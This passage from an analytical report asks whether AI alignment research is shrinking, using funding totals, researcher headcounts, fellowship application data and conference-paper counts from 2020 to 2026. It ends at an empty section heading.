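No funder in the bulletin publishes a yearly figure for alignment research alone. The closest figure is from Coefficient, which said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Fieldbuilding means training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. Security could include protecting a company's models from theft, which has little to do with aligning them.

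Even so, the $351 million figure makes it unlikely that Coefficient's alignment funding in 2025 was at or below half its 2022 level. Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on all kinds of AI safety in 2022. If all of that went to alignment, which is certainly an exaggeration, half would be $36.5 million, so alignment's share of the $351 million would have to be below about 10%. With the rough estimate of $45 million for technical work other than evaluations in 2022, the share would have to be below about 6%.

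The other large funders mostly support work other than alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of models, and only the last overlaps much with alignment. Within AI, Macroscopic is interested in misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and its $100 million must also cover animal welfare. Astralis supports governance and international cooperation, especially in Asia and Europe. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The amounts in the bulletin that most clearly support alignment are among the smallest. For example, a fund for research on corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to accept correction, awarded roughly $207,000 in 2026.

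A reasonable guess is that alignment receives well under half of the $1.85 billion. Even a tenth would be $185 million, more than McAleese found for all of AI safety in 2024. If half the plans came to nothing, that tenth would be $93 million. A critic who says that most of the new money is for something other than alignment is probably right, but that doesn't mean alignment has less than before.

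The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is unusual in being both large and explicitly about alignment. It is a pooled fund of over £27 million, whose backers include the British government, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. The first round drew more than 800 applications for 60 awards, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. If the whole fund went to that round, the average award would be about £450,000. The low success rate suggests that there were many more willing researchers than this fund could support, but it does not by itself indicate a shortage of money, since a large new fund attracts people who would not otherwise have applied.

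The institute had announced a second round but later said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. There are so few funds of this kind that the end of this one would matter more to alignment than the loss of £27 million would to AI safety as a whole.

Grant totals leave out what frontier labs spend on their own alignment researchers, which the labs do not publish. McAleese tried to estimate it by multiplying a guess at the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He took the factor of two from the tax returns of two nonprofits, where total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times the wage bill. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a start-up called Conjecture, this gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He assumed small teams, with 10 to 40 people at Anthropic and 5 to 20 at OpenAI, and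 thought the estimate conservative because companies spend so much more on computing than nonprofits do.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, and the true figure is probably many times higher. This is the most serious gap in the funding record, because a lab could disband or triple its alignment team without changing any figure in this section. Manifund's table also leaves out support in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, or $50 million a year if spread evenly.

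### The funds that closed

While the total was growing, several funds shut down or stopped making grants. The best known is the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Until 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it gave $1.2 million in 20 grants, and the two available records for 2026 list $0.69 million and $1.52 million. Both years are far below half the earlier level, so if the fund had been the whole field, the money part of the winter test would be close to met.

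Its outgoing managers blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. They did not say that donors had given up on AI safety, and several planned to continue making grants elsewhere. Of the remaining $3.7 million, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and about $0.9 million was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

A researcher living on such grants would have noticed the decline well before the fund closed. According to McAleese, the fund's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund paid for people to learn the subject, change careers or work alone for a few months, which larger foundations seldom consider worth the effort. BlueDot has taken over part of this role. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 career transition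 grants, averaging about $59,000. These totaled $9.15 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund used to give in a year. But BlueDot's grants also cover biosecurity, and a career transition grant is not the same as paying an established independent researcher to continue.

Other contractions were small. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a $10 million AI Safety Fund in 2023 that now appears to be winding down, with no new grantees in 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. Three Schmidt Sciences calls for AI safety proposals closed during 2026, and by November it had announced no winners, although it had expected to decide on two of the calls by the summer. Longview is closing one of its funds. The Long-Term Future Fund at its largest would be about 0.3% of the 2026 total, and the Frontier Model Forum's fund, if it had spent all its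 money in one year, about 0.5%. Still, someone who relied on these sources could reasonably believe that AI safety funding was running out.

### What it would take to halve the total

Coefficient accounts for about 54% of the money expected in 2026, so the total is most vulnerable to a cut by Coefficient. If every other funder carried on as planned, Coefficient would have to cut its giving by about 93%, or $926 million, for the total to halve. The field depended more on Coefficient in 2025, when it supplied 72% of the money in the table and a cut of about 69% would have halved the total.

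A single donor rarely cuts its giving by 93% unless it fails, as FTX did. The greater danger is that several donors lose money at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other frontier labs lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how much of AI safety's funding would go with them. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI".

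If he is right about them, four of the funders in the table depend heavily on AI shares: Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, SFF and Lightcone Commons. They account for $1,359 million, or 73% of the 2026 total. The fall in total funding is then roughly

fall in total = 0.73 × *d* × *e*

where *d* is the drop in AI shares and *e* is the extent to which these donors' giving follows it. At *e* = 1 their giving falls as fast as the shares, and at *e* = 0.5 it falls half as fast. An 80% crash with *e* = 1 would cut total funding by 59%. With *e* = 0.5 the cut would be 29%. For an 80% crash to halve the total, *e* would have to be at least 0.85.

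| Scenario | What is left of $1,852m | Share of 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | $1,602m | 87% |
| Coefficient halves its giving | $1,352m | 73% |
| All four AI-dependent funders halve their giving | $1,173m | 63% |
| Coefficient gives nothing | $852m | 46% |
| All four AI-dependent funders cut by 80% | $765m | 41% |

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and at the software company Asana, so an *e* as high as 0.85 seems unlikely for Coefficient unless a crash in AI also brought down the rest of the technology sector. That could happen. Anthropic employees have told one of Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter was not sure they were right. A foundation can also offset some of the loss by spending a larger share of what it has left. The remaining 27% of the money is also at some risk, since Longview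 does not name most of its donors and Macroscopic invests for profit in the areas it cares about. Astralis is probably better protected because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

Even the worst scenario in the table leaves $765 million, about a third more than funders gave in 2025. If funding stayed that low for two years, the drop from the peak would meet the funding condition for a winter. Organisations that had hired because of the 2026 money would have to lay people off. But the test also requires the number of researchers or publications to halve, which would not necessarily happen, since the field managed on less in 2025.

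Nobody knows the chance of such a crash. One commenter on Chen's questions thought it was "not that low", and cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude as, if anything, too low. Another wondered whether the loss would matter, because money for safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. This second comment has some merit, because alignment researchers would have more time if companies stopped building more powerful systems. But someone would still have to pay them, and a team that breaks up in a crash may not come back together when AI recovers.

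Anthropic's stock market listing has made these questions more pressing. The company listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, and they closed that day just above $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). They rose even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes investors who had embraced the AI boom but now doubted that the returns would justify its spending and debt.

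The listing matters to alignment because some of Anthropic's shareholders may fund the field. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $120 billion. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, the field would receive $1.2 billion a year, more than Coefficient planned for 2026. Many employees also intend to give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on their choices, and AI safety has long been one of that movement's main causes.

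Forecasts of the amount vary widely. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given under $5 billion to AI safety in total by the middle of 2026. Its *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites a projection by Nan Ransohoff that the field could receive that much every year. In September, Stan wrote of $40 billion a year, more than twenty times Manifund's total for 2026, but this depended on the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The forecast money should count as zero in the test until somebody makes a grant, because the founders' pledges are not legally binding and do not commit any particular share to AI safety, and insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

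If the money does come, it will make the field richer but also more dependent on the price of AI shares. If Anthropic's founders gave a hypothetical $1.2 billion a year on top of the 2026 plans, total funding would rise to about $3.05 billion, and the share from AI-dependent donors would rise from 73% to 84%. If AI shares then fell 80% and those donors cut their giving by the same proportion, total funding would fall by 67%, compared with 59% without the new money, but about $1 billion a year would remain.

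## Counting the researchers

More money for AI safety does not guarantee more people working on it, because organisations still have to find people to hire. The most detailed headcount so far is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical AI safety work in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. This suggests that the field grew, though his method could not have detected some kinds of decline.

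### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimated the number of FTEs at each. He based each estimate, which he calls an intuitive guess, on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced. Three of the organisations had closed by 2025, and the other 67 had 604 FTEs in total. He fitted an exponential curve to the annual totals from 2010 to 2025, which gave a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate the field doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years. The two headline figures imply slightly faster growth, of 26% a year.

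He lists policy, governance and advocacy separately, and found about 500 FTEs there in 2025, compared with 100 in 2022. That would mean growth of 71% a year, but his fitted rate is only about 30%, which suggests that the earlier count missed many people.

Even the technical list covers much more than alignment. It includes companies that sell AI security, a forecasting group, and 38 FTEs at MATS and Constellation, two organisations that mostly support other people's research.

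### Why a shrinking team would not show

McAleese had headcounts only for 2025, so to draw his curve for earlier years he assumed that each organisation had been its 2025 size since it was founded. For example, he counts 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind in both 2025 and 2010, when it was a new start-up. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

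This assumption makes the count a poor way to detect a winter. If a team shrinks from 100 people to 40, the next edition will list 40 for every year, which hides the fall. The count lists OpenAI at 15 FTEs for every year from 2016, although its Superalignment team formed and collapsed during that time. Only a complete closure lowers the total, and the three closures on the list removed 25 FTEs.

The assumption also affects the growth rate. In his 2022 post, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size. The two assumptions give very different figures for 2022 when applied to the 2025 list.

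| Source of the 2022 figure | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 300 | 604 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 2025 list, constant headcounts | 386 | 604 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| 2025 list, straight-line growth from one person | about 160 | 604 | 56% | 1.6 years |

The first row is the most useful because it compares two headcounts made three years apart, so it could show a fall in the number of researchers. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, since McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time.

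Organisations that started in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 FTEs, which is about 80% of the increase since 2022. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, the testing organisation METR with 31 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. Older organisations have the other 361 FTEs, compared with 300 in 2022, and some of that difference comes from groups that McAleese missed the first time. Older organisations as a group may therefore have grown little or not at all, and some may have lost people to the newer ones.

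With each organisation's headcount held constant, the yearly totals also flatten towards the end, growing only about 8% a year from 522 in 2023 to 604 in 2025. One reader thought the curve was starting to look S-shaped. McAleese replied that it was only September, so he had not yet captured all the organisations that would start in 2025. The flattening is also doubtful because growth in this series comes only from new organisations, so it would slow if people founded fewer of them, even if every existing team were hiring quickly.

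### How many people are missing?

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. He had estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but his new estimate for that year is more than 100. The reader argued that if each new count includes people missing from the last one, the 2025 count is probably also too low, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

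McAleese said he revised the figures because he had added organisations and switched to constant headcounts. The switch weakens the reader's calculation, because it raises the figures for early years even though no new researchers were found. The count is still very likely too low. It leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and it includes few Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated that the centre had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10.

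The growth rate still holds if the 2022 count missed a similar proportion of people. If both headline figures could be wrong by 25%, the Census Bureau's check gives 300 / √(75² + 150²) ≈ 1.79, so the growth is real. If they could be wrong by 50%, the result is about 0.89, and the growth could be noise. The 25% case seems closer to the truth for a comparison over time, because both counts probably err in the same direction.

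### The frontier labs

The largest gap is probably at the frontier labs. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which add up to 15% of his total. One reader was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had used published research agendas and papers, and counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating such fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

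Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the labs' safety teams as a share of all their staff instead.

| Lab | Safety team as a share of all staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% |
| OpenAI | under 3% |
| Meta | under 2% |
| xAI | under 1% |

These are upper limits, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. But the limits allow for much larger teams than McAleese found. For instance, three per cent of a company with 3,000 employees is 90 people.

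The shares cover only one year, so they don't show a trend. A lower share in a later edition would not by itself mean that the team had shrunk.

At the labs, the count depends even more on what qualifies as safety work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on "iterative alignment", the routine training of models to behave better. That is almost as many people as McAleese counts in the entire technical field.

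### Job postings into 2026

McAleese's count stops in September 2025, but some data on vacancies continue into 2026. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for roles that could help reduce the largest risks from AI. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Postings levelled off during 2024 but reached a record in January 2025.

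Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed AI safety and security roles on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. If her category matches the one 80,000 Hours uses, subtracting the 2023 and 2024 postings from her total leaves roughly 120 a month from January 2025 onwards, about 15% more than in 2024. A drop in growth from 67% to 15% would be a slowdown by this reference's definition. But 80,000 Hours had become better at finding jobs, which probably exaggerated the earlier growth.

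Job postings are a rough guide to the number of alignment researchers. Only 43% of those in Zurek's data called for research skills. At AI companies, which posted 645 of the roles, information security skills were listed more often than research skills. Employers also fill some jobs without advertising them and advertise others several times. A vacancy can also mean that somebody has left, so a shrinking field that replaced most of the people it lost would still post many jobs.

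The series also becomes harder to interpret after the middle of 2026. In July, 80,000 Hours removed mid-career and senior roles outside AI from its job board and loosened its criteria for early-career ones (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). AI's share of the board will therefore jump even if hiring doesn't change. The number of AI postings may rise too, if staff now spend more time looking for them.

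### Applications, places and jobs

Training programmes might give an earlier sign of change, since people usually pass through them before they appear in a headcount. The largest is MATS, a research fellowship that matches newcomers with established researchers for about three months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the summer of 2024, 1,454 for the summer of 2025 and 2,210 for the summer of 2026. Winter cohorts had fewer applications, but these also rose, from 878 in 2025 to 1,296 in 2026.

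Places have grown more slowly. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for that summer's programme, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to a fundraising post by its co-leader Ryan Kidd, MATS was taking 100 fellows twice a year by late 2025 and wanted to add a third cohort in autumn 2026. It had about seven places for every 100 applicants in summer 2025 and between five and six a year later. Acceptance rates at other programmes may not have changed. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* includes a rough guess that they had held steady for two years because places had kept up with interest. Its example is the Pivotal fellowship, which went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

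The number of people employed in the field seems to be growing more slowly than either applications or places. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year and "deployed research talent" by only 25%. If both rates held for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple. His figure for applications looks high compared with MATS's own data, in which they grew by about 37% a year between the summers of 2024 and 2026. The 25% is close to McAleese's estimate, but this is weak confirmation because Kidd supplied some of the data on organisations that McAleese used.

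Applications can rise because more people want to work on alignment, or because the people who already want to are not finding jobs. Suppose that 1,000 new people apply to a programme every year, that it has 100 places, and that half of those it rejects try again the next year. Applications will rise from 1,000 to 1,450, then to 1,675, and eventually settle at 1,900, almost doubling even though interest hasn't changed. In a real winter, researchers who had lost their jobs might also apply, raising the number further.

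Some of this is probably happening, since MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. MATS (2026) found that returning applicants did better than first-time ones, and recommended tracking them by their earlier cohort and result. That would help separate new interest from repeat attempts.

Conditions outside the field also affect how many people apply to work in it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with people trying to enter the field and people who run organisations in it. It describes 670 applications for a single special-projects job and attributes part of the interest to job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies. Recruiters also complained about applications written by AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which reports a survey of 91 organisations, found that the 80,000 Hours job board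 was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024.

Yet many posts stay open for months, so a shortage of jobs cannot be the whole explanation. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and heard that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors. They therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision, so graduates may face many rejections even while research leads struggle to fill posts. Some larger organisations could supervise more people but were constrained by internal headcount limits. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of open roles at eight safety organisations in 2026 had explicitly senior titles.

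The best sign of a slowdown in the pipeline would be a fall in the share of fellows who find work in the field. Kidd reported in 2025 that 80% of MATS fellows from before that year were working on AI safety. By late 2026, MATS reported 75% for fellows from before 2026. This could be an early sign that jobs are getting harder to find, but the newest graduates have had less time to look, and the wording changed from "AI safety" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security". A five-point fall is too small to interpret without figures for each cohort.

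MATS has survey answers by cohort, but they are not much help. Only 123 former fellows responded in 2025, and MATS warns that successful fellows were more likely to take part. The results table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the summary gives 50% to 80% or more. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles from several programmes instead, but it covers only a third to a half of their former fellows and relies on quick judgements about who works in AI safety.

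Future figures from MATS will also be harder to compare with past ones. The name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The winter 2027 programme has tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, so more places at MATS will not necessarily mean more alignment researchers.

### A better yearly count

To detect a winter, a count would need to follow the same organisations from year to year. The counters would set the panel on a fixed date, say 1 October, and include the frontier labs, government institutes, nonprofits, companies and a sample of university groups. An organisation that closed would stay on the panel with a headcount of zero. New organisations would go on a separate list to show how much growth came from them.

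For each organisation, the counters would record who had joined and who had left since the previous October:

headcount this year = headcount last year + joiners − leavers

A count of alignment researchers would also need to record where people went when they left. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and keeps working on alignment doesn't change the total. One who moves to a product team at the same company reduces the total by one, even though the company's overall headcount stays the same.

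Suppose a panel starts with 500 researchers, 90 join and 140 leave, and new organisations employ another 80. The panel has shrunk by 10% to 450, while the whole field has grown by 6% to 530. Under McAleese's method, the older organisations would have 450 people in both years, and the field would appear to have grown by 18%, from 450 to 530.

The counters would need a written rule about who qualifies. For example, they could count people who spend at least half their time on alignment research, convert them to full-time equivalents, and keep a separate total for the rest of technical safety. If labs won't give numbers, the counters could list the people named on the labs' safety papers and check whether each one still works there. That would miss anyone who doesn't publish, but in the same way each year. Two people should count some of the organisations independently, so that the gap between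 their results can be used to estimate the margin of error.

Arb Research spent two hours on each entry in its review. At that rate, a panel of 70 organisations would take only 140 hours, or about four working weeks for one person. The count could also start with past years, since web archives keep old copies of many team pages. Counting the names on the pages from 2022, 2023 and 2024 would replace McAleese's constant headcounts with real ones, at least for the organisations that list their staff.

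## Counting the publications

Papers are easier to count than researchers because conferences publish full lists of what they accept, but it is hard to decide which papers are about safety. In the most detailed attempt, Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The 2025 count was a record, so this series shows no winter up to then. It is less clear how much of the growth is new research, and conference papers come out too late to show a fall that began in 2026.

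### How Silva and Oduro counted

Silva and Oduro collected the title and abstract of every main-programme paper that the ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) supplied 76.5% of the papers. Three conferences on language processing supplied 21.1%, and three small ones on ethics and society supplied the rest. They left out workshops, demonstrations and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. They also dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, which left 69,290.

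A language model then sorted the papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability, and everything else. Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took this definition from the safety policies of frontier labs and the field's research agendas. It is narrower than many definitions of AI safety. For example, work that makes an ordinary image classifier more dependable counts as reliability.

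In the first of two sorting stages, an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read each title and abstract. It was instructed to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. It kept 3,172 papers as safety. In the second stage, a variant of the same model used a prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of borderline cases, to score how central safety was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as any other, and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers that scored 1, leaving 2,182.

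| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The paper shows 2021 and 2022 only on a chart, so their combined figure comes from subtracting the other years from the total.

The number of safety papers grew by 121% in 2025, compared with an average of 103% a year from 2020 to 2024. The conferences added 702 safety papers in 2025, up from 420 in 2024. Compared with 2024 alone, 2025 would just qualify as a slowdown, because the growth rate fell by more than half from an exceptional 263%. Safety's share of all accepted papers also rose, so there was no relative decline at these conferences.

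Alignment papers are very unlikely to have halved in 2025 while safety papers as a whole doubled. Interpretability, together with a handful of papers on monitoring, made up 32.5% of that year's safety papers, or about 417. Even if all 580 safety papers in 2024 had been about alignment, half of them would be 290. This comparison counts interpretability as alignment, so someone who excludes it would need a separate count.

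### How far to trust the classifier

Silva and Oduro reran both stages on samples of papers with a second model, Google's Gemma 4. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers. Simple agreement can mislead, though, because two models that rejected almost everything would agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

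κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 0 when the models agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.89 for the first stage, which is very good. When deciding in the second stage whether to confirm or discard a paper, the models agreed 85% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so kappa was only (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. Silva and Oduro call this decision their weakest label.

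One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In the first stage, the author agreed with the second model in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 the original model had kept a paper that it should have dropped. In the second stage, the author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Most of the errors were therefore wrongly kept papers, which the design allowed for, and the second stage seems better than one would expect from its kappa. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so some of those classifications could be wrong too.

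The 2020 figure is the most sensitive to error. If the method wrongly counted just 0.3% of the papers on other subjects, about 21 of the papers counted in 2020 and 57 of those counted in 2025 would be mistakes. Removing them would leave 13 papers in 2020 and 1,225 in 2025, and the growth would be 94-fold instead of 38-fold. The multiple is therefore imprecise, but no plausible error of this kind would turn the rise into a fall.

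### What Silva and Oduro conclude

Silva and Oduro complain that safety research has overtaken ethics and neglects racial harm. They were not asking whether safety research is in good health. Their complaint draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity. They think people follow the same habit when they count some harms from AI as catastrophes and others merely as bias.

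Their figures support much of this. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Silva and Oduro's definitions usually assign social bias in language models to ethics, which partly explains the shortage of papers about race under safety. They acknowledge this, and they also use measures that do not depend on the classes. They found 254 papers focused on race, and only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Some of these papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but still presented the harm as a matter of ethics. These findings are the most persuasive part of the case because safety's own methods cause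 the harm.

The complaint is about what safety research leaves out, so it can be true even if that research is growing rapidly. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so the figures do not show that safety grew at the expense of ethics.

### Why other counts differ

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research stay within one field or the other. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshop papers. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove papers whose main subject was something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

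The 2,874 papers are 2.8% of the collection, which is coincidentally close to the 3.1% that Silva and Oduro found over the six years. Silva and Oduro checked how they had classified the papers that appear in both collections. Of those that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, they had put only 27% in their own safety class, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition of safety that includes robustness of all kinds. The two teams agreed much more about ethics, where the overlap was 81%.

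Roytburg and Miller's collection also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the databases they used. Those two conferences supplied 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Anyone who plotted the earlier collection by year could therefore mistake this gap in the data for a slowdown in 2025.

Strauss and colleagues found a far higher share, about one in eight, when they compared corporate and academic research on generative AI only. Their definition also covers bias, privacy and policy. After they divided credit for joint papers among institutions, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

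| Count | Safety papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 69,290 main-programme papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874, plus 609 on both safety and ethics | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, 2020–2025, with gaps in 2025 | 2.8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | 9,439 generative AI papers from eleven institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

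The only figures that extend into 2026 are for China. Concordia AI, which tracks AI safety there, counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The figures come from a report Concordia released on 14 July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. An earlier edition of the report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. If Concordia kept the same definition, monthly output almost quadrupled in about two years. The number of research groups it considers important also rose, from 11 to 28, and 20 of the 28 are at universities.

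Two individual months are weak evidence of a trend, because authors tend to post papers around conference deadlines. June comes just after the NeurIPS deadline, so it may be a busy month. If it is, the underlying growth since then is larger than the difference between the two figures. The Chinese figures also show that publications can rise without much philanthropic money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes technical safety research in China as still growing, although independent groups there have "basically no money".

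### What conference counts miss

Silva and Oduro also collected papers from 2026, but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. Because of the usual publication delay, the 2025 papers mostly describe research from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Their table would therefore not show a collapse in alignment research that began in January 2026.

A lot of safety work never reaches a conference. Researchers post it on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and labs put it on their own websites. When Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a large open database of research, they found no papers from Anthropic and had to copy the company's publications from its website. Their data still seem to lack the final version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations by then.

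Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers in six years on four subjects combined: controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. They conclude that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. The count may be low partly because they excluded preprints and company reports, where some of this work may appear. They also assigned each paper one main topic, so a red-teaming paper that tests for deception may be counted only under red-teaming.

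A change in where researchers publish can look like a change in how much research they do. Suppose researchers produce 200 pieces of safety work every year, and the share they send to conferences rises from 10% to 60%. The conference count will rise from 20 to 120 with no increase in research. This effect has probably inflated the growth since 2020, when more of the field wrote mainly for forums, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if only one piece of work in ten reached the ten conferences in 2020, the field would have produced about 340 pieces that year, roughly a quarter of the number of conference papers alone in 2025.

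The labs also keep some results to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that the institutions they studied published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and note that it is now also home to the Gemini product. The decline was in generative AI research overall, so it does not show that DeepMind published less on safety. But a lab could publish fewer papers because it changed its publication policy, while still doing the same research.

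Chinese companies may also safety-test many models without publishing the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for only 31 of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

### When ordinary work becomes safety work

A classifier that sorts papers by their abstracts depends on how authors describe their work. If safety attracts money or attention, someone with a method for making chatbots follow instructions more reliably can present it as alignment, and a count will include it even though the research hasn't changed. Silva and Oduro reduced this problem by putting general reliability gains in a separate class and discarding papers that mention safety only in passing. But they used only the abstracts, and an author who wants to stress safety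 will do it there.

Their own definition also moves some work into the safety category without any author trying to relabel it. Research on attacks that fool a model counts as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model, and as safety if it is a large language model. A researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2025 would move into the safety count just by changing targets. Many people made that change after ChatGPT appeared. The distinction is defensible, because a manipulated chatbot may do more damage, but it makes the safety count grow faster than the number of people working on this kind of problem. Adding the reliability papers to the safety papers for each year would show how much of the growth remains.

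Relabelling can also hide research, as it did when work on neural networks continued under other names. Authors may also write more papers, perhaps with help from AI. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety's share of papers is more useful here than the number of safety papers, since easier writing should affect other subjects about as much.

### How a 10% error distorts a small share

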